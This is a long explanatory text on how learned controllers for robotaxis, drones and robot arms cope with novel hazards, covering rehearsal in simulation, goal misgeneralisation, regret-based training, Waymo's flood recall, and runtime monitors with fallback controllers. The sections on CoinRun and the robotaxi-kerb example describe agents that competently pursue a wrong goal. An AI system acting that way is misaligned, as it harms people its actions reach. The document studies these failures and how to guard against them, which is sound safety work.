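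A search can only rearrange what the simulator already contains. Waymo (2026) describes a model that avoids this limit by generating new scenes as camera images and matching lidar (laser distance) readings. The model builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place road users in it, or replay a real drive with different actions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo gives no figures on how much the model improves its cars' driving. A generated flood could also look realistic but misrepresent how a car handles in deep water.

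Real recordings of such events are scarce. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public Waymo dataset of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, contains about 12 hours of recordings.

Designers can also let a controller's failures determine what it practises next. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, rebuilt real street scenes in 3D and inserted a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. They grouped the scenarios by how many seconds the car had left when the pedestrian came into view, from 1.1 to 2. After each round of training, group b received this share of the new scenarios:

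q(b) = max{m(b), ε} / Σ max{m(b′), ε}

Here m(b) is the controller's failure rate in group b, the sum runs over all groups, and ε is a small number that keeps any group from disappearing. After five rounds, a model called ReCogDrive planned no collision in 76.5% of test scenarios, up from 39%. A second model improved from 26.1% to 57.9%. Both models were tested on new streets in the same emergency they had practised.

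On a full-size car, ReCogDrive passed the pedestrian safely in one of five runs before the training and four of five after it. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the trained model's favour about one time in ten.

Both models improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the vehicle that blocked their view. They still braked only weakly once the pedestrian appeared. This behaviour would also help if a dog or a bicycle came out, but it would help much less if a pedestrian stepped out from behind something the models don't recognise as a reason to slow.

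### Putting a limit on harm

In rehearsal, designers can penalise harm or set a limit on it. With a penalty, they have to decide in advance how much progress is worth how much harm. With a limit, they decide how much expected harm is acceptable and let training find the best policy that stays below it:

maximise E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  
subject to E [ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

C is the harm at each moment, and d is the limit. The first line is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning. The safety budget in *SPiDR* is a constraint of this kind. A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

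maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E [ Σₜ γᵗ R ] − λ · ( E [ Σₜ γᵗ C ] − d )

The training algorithm raises λ while expected harm is above d, which makes the policy more careful, and lowers λ when expected harm falls below d.

The limit applies to an average over the rehearsed situations. Suppose the road is fully blocked on one in 1,000 simulated trips, and the car crashes on all of those trips and no others. Its average is 0.001 crashes per trip, which satisfies a limit of 0.002. Designers could set a separate limit for blocked roads only if they had thought of that situation.

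A policy can also satisfy a limit on harm by hardly moving. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues paired every scenario with a copy without the pedestrian, and they rejected any version of a model that braked unnecessarily in more than 10% of the copies. ReCogDrive avoided collisions in 76.5% of scenarios when trained with the copies. When trained without them, it avoided collisions in 94.4% because it had learned to brake indiscriminately, so a designer who looked only at collisions would have chosen the wrong version.

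### Different rules with the same score

Suppose a robotaxi has rehearsed braking only for a stalled lorry. At least two rules would fit everything it practised:

| Situation | "Brake when something is ahead" | "Brake when a lorry is ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road (rehearsed) | Drive on | Drive on |
| Stalled lorry (rehearsed) | Brake | Brake |
| Fallen tree (new) | Brake | Drive on |

The rules lead to the same action in every rehearsed situation, so they produce the same reward and the same harm. Neither more practice with lorries nor a stricter limit on harm can distinguish between them. Which rule the network learns depends on other things, such as which feature is easier to learn.

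Some driving models seem to have learned narrow rules. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from simulated roadworks, TransFuser++'s score for driving quality and success fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the sign in place. The two models had apparently learned to avoid roadworks by relying on different cues, neither of which was the obstruction itself. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely around a mailbox that stood on the centre line but was not in its way, probably because cones often stand there.

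Results were more encouraging on routes where the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing the road. The four strongest models lost only 7.2% of their scores on average. The models that label the objects they detect were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. So these models learned something between the two rules in the table.

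The models' response to pedestrians generalised less well than it first appeared. SimLingo, which drives with the help of a language model, almost always succeeded on the ordinary versions of the routes with pedestrians walking along the lane. On the altered versions, it collided in 87% of cases and often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. In ambiguous situations, the models mostly kept following the lane, which a default output averaged over ordinary driving would also favour.

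### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

A controller that fails in a new situation may have lost its skills, or it may keep them and use them for the wrong purpose, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching it was the only way to earn a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

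The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the reward wasn't at fault. But running to the right had always led to the coin in training, and it was probably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation needs training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. Nearly every real task meets both conditions. The researchers also point out that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

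An agent that ignores the coin may still hit it on the way, so its collection rate might look like partial success. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A low crash rate could mislead in the same way, because a robotaxi's usual path might happen to go past many obstacles.

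In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi is trained on rehearsed emergencies that all end safely at the right-hand kerb. The designers want the car to learn to reach a safe place, but learning to reach the kerb would earn the same reward. If people were sheltering at the kerb during a later emergency, a car that had learned to reach the kerb would steer skilfully towards them.

Varying the feature that an agent would otherwise rely on helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to go for the coin if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in a maze where a mouse has to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.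 The levels in these games already differed in many other ways, but that variety didn't help while the coin or the cheese stayed in the same place.

### Habits that depend on driving well

In CoinRun, the researchers deliberately put the coin where it would mislead the agent. A policy can also create a misleading pattern by itself. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a small maze, where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once the agent has learned a separate route to each goal, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its route shows which colour the signal was. When the researchers add a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other, it can no longer choose the correct goal.

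They call this policy confounding. If Φ(s) is the part of situation s that the agent still uses, its policy π has confounded that part when, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or when the same mismatch affects what happens next. The left side is the reward for situations that the policy actually reaches. The "do" on the right brings in every situation that shares the same features, including those the policy would never enter by itself. In the maze, arriving at the green goal always pays +1 under the learned policy. If ice can push the agent onto the green route, arriving there may pay +1 or −1, depending on the forgotten signal.

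Performance on the ice first rose during training and then fell once the agent had settled on its usual routes, so further training made an already good policy more fragile. An algorithm that kept 100,000 past experiences and continued to learn from them coped with the ice, but it got worse when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones also helped in this maze, though noise wasn't enough in another, where the agent had to collect a key. Too much noise also changes which policy is best. These are toy problems, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic ones.

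For example, a well-trained car always slows before a sharp bend, so the sight of the bend predicts a low speed, and the network could learn to steer without using the speedometer. If the car slides into the bend too fast, the network will steer as if the car were moving slowly.

Recordings of good drivers have a related gap, because they may not include the dangerous situations a learned controller gets itself into. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, found that the driving model SimLingo came much closer to collisions when driving on its own than in any of its training examples. They let it drive in simulation until it got into trouble, had an expert program take over, and trained it on what the expert did.

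This works only if the expert's response is good. In about 30% of the moments before a collision, the plan of a widely used expert program would still have led to a crash, partly because the program responded to moving road users mainly by braking along its planned path, even when braking could no longer prevent the collision. Zhong and colleagues also let it shift sideways and, inside junctions, keep moving at a quarter or half of its speed, since stopping there may be undesirable. They restricted the expert's view to what SimLingo could see, so that SimLingo would not have to imitate reactions to hazards it could not see.

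The additional training raised SimLingo's success rate from 55% to 66% on the altered routes designed by Gerstenecker and colleagues. The training had used other routes, so this is decent evidence that practice in getting out of trouble carries over to new situations, although about a third of the trips still failed.

### Letting an adversary choose the rehearsals

Designers rarely know which feature to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they knew that the coin's position mattered because they had fixed it themselves. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose having an adversary look for the situations in which the policy falls furthest short of what was possible. The shortfall is called regret:

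G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Training then aims to

minimise over π [ max over θ of G(π; θ) ]

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a policy with the wrong goal earns 1 in 99% of training situations and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop at this policy. An adversary that selects the situations with the highest regret would choose only from the remaining 1%, where the regret is 1, so the policy would have to change.

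Searching for scenes with high regret is also better than searching for those with the lowest reward. If a pedestrian steps out one metre ahead of a moving car, every policy does badly. An adversary searching for low rewards might choose this scene repeatedly, though the car could learn little from it. The scene's regret is close to zero because no policy could have done much better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible under any mix of situations the adversary can choose from. The basic proof assumes the policy can observe everything relevant about the situation. They tested regret-based training in three small grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that could reveal the wrong goal. In two of the worlds, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong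 goal until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the third, about 1% was enough. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were revealing.

The strongest version worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but it calculated the best achievable reward exactly, which designers usually cannot do. When the same kind of adversary had to estimate that reward from the agent's own attempts in the keys-and-chests world, it did worse than plain domain randomisation. If no training levels were revealing, the adversary could help only if it could create some.

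The guarantee depends on which situations the simulator can generate. If it contains no flooded roads, the adversary can't choose one. The reward must also be right in rare situations, where designers are most likely to have written it carelessly, as with the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*. Even a policy with no regret inside the simulator remains vulnerable to shifts the simulator doesn't cover, such as those in the counterfactual harm theorem.

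### How controllers do on hazards held out of training

Evidence from more realistic systems also suggests that variety matters more than volume. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compared models that predict how traffic scenes develop. With the same number of training scenarios, a model trained on two datasets from different places predicted one of them better than a model trained only on the other. It also did better than a model trained only on the dataset used for the test, though that model's training was unstable. The study measured prediction error, so it doesn't show that a car would drive more safely. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) finetuned robot policies by trial and error and found that more training on the same tasks did not steadily improve performance on unfamiliar ones.

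Practice without human demonstrations may also help. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trained a camera-based driving policy with a teacher that had learned through self-play (practice in simulation against copies of itself). On simulated routes where other vehicles may drive into the car, the policy scored 0.490, compared with 0.360 for the best model trained by imitation. The strongest rival, another published method, came within 0.038 of the new policy.

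Yet models that drive well on familiar tests can still handle hazards poorly, even those that human drivers consider routine. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models on 100 routes with roadworks, jaywalkers and people hidden from view. LEAD's driving score was 39.95, compared with 94.70 on a standard test, and SimLingo's was 41.00, compared with 85.07. The simulated towns were among those used in training. The routes had no matched familiar versions for comparison, so part of the gap may simply reflect their greater difficulty.

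In one scene, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. LEAD had 1.2 seconds to react after the child became visible, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. At that speed a car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, so even immediate hard braking would barely have been enough. A slower approach in the dark would have left more room to stop.

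Robot arms show similar losses. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware, for example by moving a camera or wearing down the gripper pads. The average success rate of its robot policies fell from 93.2% to 50.9% at the highest severity. Training with altered images didn't help with faults that left the images unchanged. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven policies succeeded in 79–97% of ordinary trials and about 40–63% of disturbed ones. The ordinary score was a poor guide to robustness. One policy succeeded in 94% of ordinary trials and 58% of disturbed ones, while another succeeded in 95% and 50%.

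These scores can improve quickly. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 94% on the altered routes that Gerstenecker and colleagues designed, but it adds components that intervene while the car is driving, so training alone doesn't account for the result.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a car completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

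p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The test rules out failure rates above about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. When no trial fails, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The bound covers only situations drawn in the same way as the trials. If 1% of the 3,000 trials had a blocked road, the bound for blocked roads alone is based on 30 passes and is about 9.5%. If none had a flooded road, the test gives no bound for floods. The trials also have to be independent. Luo and colleagues tested on 200 scenarios built from 20 street scenes, so a model that handles one scene well may pass several related scenarios for the same reason.

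Driving on public roads tests more realistic situations, but it is slow. Cruise estimated that the flaw behind its crash could have caused a dangerous collision as rarely as once per 100 million miles. Ruling out that rate would take about 300 million miles on the same software without such a collision. Waymo's whole fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026.

Testing a controller where it trained can also make it seem to have learned more than it has. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared driving models that had trained at the test locations with models that had not. At a wide junction in Boston without lane markings, two models that had trained there followed the route of the training drives and scored 0.90 out of 1. When the same models were trained elsewhere, one turned right and left the road, scoring 0, and the other drifted left but still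 scored 0.84. The higher scores came partly from remembering the junction, which would not help a controller in an unfamiliar emergency.

### Repair after the event: Waymo's flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places this in San Antonio. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall the software on all 3,791 self-driving vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

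Two months earlier, Waymo had shown its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. It did not say that its cars had trained on that scene, so the incident doesn't prove that such training failed. The recall report doesn't give a cause either. But even a car that had learned to handle the scene would have practised in still water on a quiet residential street, and might not have learned what to do on a fast road.

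On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This first repair did not change how the cars responded to water, and in early May Waymo was still developing a final remedy. The restrictions were quick to apply and probably prevented similar incidents, but they work only if Waymo can anticipate the flood. If a water main burst on a dry day, they would not keep cars away, and a car with the old response would again detect the water, slow down and drive in.

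## Detecting novelty and switching to a fallback controller

Waymo's car detected the flood water and drove in anyway, so recognising a hazard does not guarantee a safe response. Designers can explicitly link detection to response by leaving the learned controller in charge of ordinary driving and adding a runtime monitor that can hand control to a simpler fallback. This limits harm only if the monitor triggers early enough for the fallback to help.

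### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the basic version of this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, describe it as a switch from an unverified advanced controller to a certified backup when a runtime monitor predicts a loss of safety. In a robotaxi, these steps might repeat ten times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding its speed at 50 km/h.
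2. The monitor predicts where the car would be after that action and checks whether the fallback could still stop it safely from there.
3. If so, the car carries out the proposed action. If not, the fallback takes over and brakes.

The main advantage is that nobody has to verify the neural network. Whatever it proposes, the car stays safe as long as the monitor and the fallback controller are correct. Some related methods intervene less. A shield replaces only the unsafe action, and a predictive safety filter adjusts the action until a model predicts that the vehicle will stay within its limits.

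The states from which the fallback can still avoid serious harm form its recovery set. Suppose the fallback brakes in a straight line and a stationary obstacle is d metres ahead. If v is the car's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration, the car is in the recovery set when

d ≥ vτ + v² / (2b)

At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 metres to stop. If the monitor raises the alarm 15 metres from an obstacle, the fallback brakes as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

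The monitor also has to act before the car reaches the edge of the recovery set. At 24 metres the car could still stop, but it covers 1.4 metres in the next tenth of a second, which would leave it too close. So the fallback has to take over at 24 metres, which is why the monitor checks the state that the proposed action leads to.

On snow, where the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², the same car needs about 55 metres to stop. A monitor calibrated for a dry road would switch about 23 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 41 km/h. The safety argument for Simplex therefore depends on a model of the world, and novelty can make that model wrong too. Driving slowly leaves more room for such errors. At 30 km/h the car can stop on snow in about 22 metres, so even the 23-metre threshold set for 50 km/h on a dry road would be enough.

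### Keeping a way out open

Some machines can't simply brake to a stop. A drone whose cameras fail still has to find somewhere safe to land.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) deal with this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by planning the fallback before anything goes wrong. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses an explicit model of the vehicle to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their drone uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the network fails, the drone can still measure its speed and tilt but not its position. It then can't avoid obstacles, but it doesn't need to once it has landed in a field with its motors off. They call such a set of states a recovery region. A simple rule that uses only the remaining sensors can keep the drone there indefinitely.

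At each step the controller computes two plans, one for the trip and one for the fallback. Let Rₖ be the set of all states the drone could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, allowing for the strongest expected wind and the largest tolerated errors in its position estimate. The plans must satisfy

Rₖ ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T  
Rₜ₊₁ ⊆ X_R, with t = T  
first action of the trip plan = first action of the fallback plan

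X is the set of permitted states and X_R is the recovery region. The method depends on the last condition, which ensures that when the drone takes one step of its trip, it also takes the first step of its fallback plan. If the alarm then sounds, the drone can carry out the rest of that plan, which it computed while its vision still worked.

This changes how the drone flies even when nothing fails. In one simulation, it had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. It slowed down and stayed able to land on one side until it found a feasible plan for landing on the other, then switched to that plan. A comparison controller looked for a landing plan only after its vision had failed, and came down in the unsafe strip. In another simulation, the drone was about to land when its vision failed, and the safe fallback was to fly up and away. An ordinary controller,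 which hadn't planned for this, crashed.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays within its limits for as long as it runs, provided that the first plan is feasible and the monitor never misses an intolerable error. The network can fail in any way, but the proof assumes that the model of the vehicle is correct, that the wind stays within its stated bounds, and that the remaining sensors are accurate.

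### Calibrating the alarm

The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, which a real machine won't have. Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and they then tested the aircraft in rain, snow and darkness. The fallback controller brakes the aircraft to a stop.

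For the alarm signal they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests novelty. This gives a score but not a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that compares each new score with scores from recorded cases:

1. Choose how much error the controller can tolerate. For the aircraft, this was 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading.
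2. Record trial runs in which the true position is known, and find the first moment in each run when the error exceeds that limit.
3. Collect the alarm scores from those moments.
4. In use, raise the alarm when the current score exceeds a chosen low rank among them.

Suppose there are 99 recorded failures and the designers accept missing 5% of new ones. The monitor then raises the alarm when the score exceeds the fifth-lowest recorded score. If a new failure comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so 5% of the time it falls among the lowest five and the monitor misses it. A poor score still meets the limit on missed failures but causes more false alarms.

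The general bound is

P(missed alarm, given a failure) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the chosen risk and n is the number of recorded failures. TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of recorded failures and the distribution of failures in use, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. It ranges from 0, if the distributions are identical, to 1, if they do not overlap.

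Novelty affects the bound through this last term. Conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that if they were all shuffled together, nobody could tell which was new. A kind of failure that nobody recorded breaks this assumption, and TV may then be so close to 1 that the bound no longer rules out anything. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions.

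They remove it by recording the trial runs with the same controller and in the same mix of weather that the aircraft later encounters. The weather is therefore new to the vision network but not to the monitor. In the extended version of the paper, Sinha and colleagues compare this to taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe and running some trials there first. The method suits changes that designers expect, but it gives little assurance about an unexpected emergency.

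Within those limits, the monitor worked well. It was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more. The rate of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even at an accepted risk of 5%. At an accepted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

Stricter risk targets require many more recorded failures. For an accepted risk of δ, a useful monitor needs at least 1/δ − 1 of them, which is 99 for a risk of 1% and 999,999 for a risk of one in a million. With fewer, the monitor can meet the target only by sounding the alarm all the time. The system also cannot return control to the network after an alarm, so a brief glitch ends the trip.

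### A guarantee of reaching the goal

Malaniya and colleagues offer a different guarantee. Their wrapper combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback, and it needs neither a model of the vehicle nor recorded failures. It uses the critic, a second network that many training methods produce along with the policy. The critic estimates the total future reward the policy will collect from a given state.

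The wrapper keeps a reference value, v_ref, which starts at the critic's first estimate. At each step the learned policy acts if

critic(s) ≥ v_ref + ν

where ν is a small positive threshold. The critic's estimate then becomes the new reference. If the estimate has not risen enough, the learned policy may still act with a probability ρₜ that shrinks over time, and otherwise the fallback acts. By default, the fallback also acts whenever the machine is already at the goal.

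To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the critic's output starts at −100 and can't exceed 0, and ν is 1. The estimate can then beat its reference at most 100 times. If ρₜ is 0.99ᵗ, the expected number of extra chances is also at most 100, since the probabilities sum to 100. Both eventually run out, and the fallback then has control permanently.

So if the fallback alone would bring the machine to the goal in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, the combination would too. The critic doesn't have to be accurate for this, but its output needs an upper limit, which designers can impose by capping it. A second theorem bounds how far the machine strays on average and how long it takes to reach the goal. It needs stronger assumptions, including that under the fallback, the machine's expected distance from the goal shrinks at a known rate from any starting state.

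In four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and steering an underwater vehicle, Malaniya and colleagues report that the wrapper could perform well while reaching the goal as often as possible. But they state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of limits on the machine's state or actions. A robotaxi that hit a cyclist and later arrived at its depot would satisfy the first theorem. The theorem also concerns the long run, whereas an emergency may be over in two seconds. And it requires a fallback that works from every state, which a car in deep water does not have.

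### What monitors measure

A monitor can look for several kinds of problem, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two that are easy to confuse. A European car that meets a Chinese traffic sign has left its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers claim it is safe. If the car meets a rare European sign that hardly appeared in its training images, it is still within that domain, but its model has a gap. A monitor that checked only the car's location would detect the first problem but not the second.

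Many monitors look for gaps in the model by measuring how far the current situation is from recorded ones. They usually compare the network's internal features, because raw images can differ in ways that don't matter. Others measure disagreement within an ensemble of models, which Filos and colleagues found can signal a coming crash. Running several large models at once takes a lot of computation. Drawing several actions from one model and measuring how much they vary takes less.

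A third approach is to train a small network to predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Such models succeed on 80–90% of the tasks they trained on but only 30–60% of new ones, so an unfamiliar task does not reliably predict failure. The researchers noticed that when one of these models fails, its features tend to move into the same area whatever the task. They trained a simple network to recognise this from recordings of runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure.

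They compared it with other signals by a measure called ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. The averages over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark were:

| Signal | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded runs | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
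| Learned failure predictor | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The distance measure, the best of several that the researchers tried, does about as well as the learned predictor on familiar tasks, but its performance drops more on new ones. Variation among actions performs almost the same on familiar and new tasks, but it is the weakest signal on both, and drawing ten actions to measure it made two of the robot models about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. The learned predictor takes less than a millisecond, but on new tasks it gives a successful run a more worrying score than a failed one more than a fifth of the time.

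None of these scores measures whether a warning comes early enough to prevent harm. *SAFE* gives real-robot examples in which the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper. If the object is a wooden block, the robot can still stop and try again, but if it is a glass of acid, the alarm is too late.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to detect failures before they happen. One part scores the current image. The other predicts how the scene's features will look after the robot's proposed movements and scores that prediction. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. When the researchers gave the predictor movements from a different run, its accuracy dropped from 76% to 67%, so it does use the proposed movements and not only the scene.

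The reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone, was about 80% both in simulation and over three tasks on a real robot. The real-robot results ranged from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates. In simulation, the first alarm came on average 40% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%.

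Their comparison shows a trade-off between accuracy and speed. One monitor based on uncertainty about actions raised its alarms 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Another, which combined novelty with action uncertainty, reached 81% on a different robot model, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through. On that same model, Liu and colleagues' monitor reached 77% with an average alarm a third of the way through, which seems the better balance. But the alarm on the real robot was only recorded, with no fallback connected to it, so nobody knows how many failures it would have prevented.

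A monitor that decides when to switch to a fallback controller should predict what will happen to the whole machine. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) train a monitor to do this in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*. In a flight simulator, they calculated all the positions and headings from which a vision-based controller would steer an aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. They labelled images from those states as dangerous and trained a classifier on 240,000 labelled images from three airports, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover.

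The classifier caught 90–97% of the dangerous images at an hour of day missing from the training data and at two new airports. It also learned to detect some causes of danger that nobody had pointed out. It flagged certain runway markings, which the controller mistook for the centre line. It also flagged a view near the runway's edge by day but accepted it at night, when the runway lights helped the controller find its position.

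These labels mark where the learned controller will fail, but the fallback may not be able to recover from there either. An aircraft half a metre from the runway's edge and heading off it is correctly labelled as dangerous, but it may be too late to brake. For a Simplex monitor, the designers would have to run the same calculation on the fallback and set the alarm to go off before the aircraft leaves the fallback's recovery set.

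### When the calibration runs no longer match

Designers often calibrate monitors for robot arms on successful runs. They record how the alarm score normally rises and falls during a task and set a limit above it. *SAFE* explains that, if successful runs are exchangeable, a new one stays below the limit throughout with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This caps false alarms at 5% of successful runs but does not cap the rate of missed failures, which matters most in an emergency.

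*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a real robot when conditions changed after calibration, with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. Detectors were scored by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With a robot model called π0, the original *SAFE* detector had an average F1 of 0.41, while a detector that labelled every run a failure would have scored 0.73.

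That comparison is a little unfair, because a score of 0.73 for constant alarms implies that about 58% of the runs failed, and constant alarms get a high F1 score when failures are common. A robot that always triggered the alarm would never complete a task. Still, 0.41 is a poor result for a monitor that people might rely on. The same kind of detector scored 0.75 with a different robot model, π0-FAST, so its reliability also depends heavily on what it monitors.

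To remedy this, the researchers disturb familiar tasks by adding distracting objects and rewording the instructions, then include these runs when they train and calibrate the detector. This raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still fall under disturbances they didn't include, and that the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Designers therefore still have to guess what will change, as they do when rehearsing emergencies.

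### What no detector can learn

Some novelty is undetectable even with a perfect method. Let P be the distribution of what the monitor observes in familiar situations and Q the distribution in a new kind of situation. For any alarm rule,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

This follows from the definition of total variation distance, since "the alarm sounds" is one of the events whose probabilities it compares. If ice looks exactly like a wet road, TV is 0 and the monitor raises the alarm on ice no more often than on ordinary wet roads. If they look slightly different, with a TV of 0.1, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate detects the ice at most 11% of the time. A better network can't raise this limit, but another sensor can, such as one that measures wheel slip.

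A second obstacle remains even when familiar and new situations look completely different, because the designers have data from P but usually not from Q. No two camera images are identical, so any useful monitor has to let some inputs pass without an alarm even though they don't exactly match any recording. A new kind of danger could consist entirely of such inputs, so no amount of familiar data is enough to train a monitor to detect every possible novelty. The designers have to assume something about how new dangers will differ, such as that they lie far from the recordings in the network's features, and the monitor's reliability depends on that assumption.

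A monitor that looks for strange images can miss dangerous scenes that look ordinary, such as the one where TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but didn't plan to brake for it. A monitor that predicts consequences, like the one in *ReAP*, has a better chance of catching them.

### Why most alarms are false

Robot benchmarks contain many failures, but dangerous moments on the road are rare. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor detects 99% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. In a million moments there are 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe moments. The share of alarms that are right is

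99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Catching more of the dangerous moments would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100, that share would still be about 1%. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 10,000 safe moments.

The same arithmetic applies to the monitors above. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. If half of all runs fail, four out of five of its alarms are correct, but if one run in 10,000 fails, only about one alarm in 2,500 is correct. Results from robots that fail half the time are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would work on a robotaxi.

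A false alarm does harm only through the fallback it triggers. In the example with 99% detection, there are 101 false alarms for every correct one, so the fallback is worth using only if a correct alarm prevents more than 101 times the harm that a false one causes. Easing off the accelerator would probably meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not, especially if a whole fleet stops at once.

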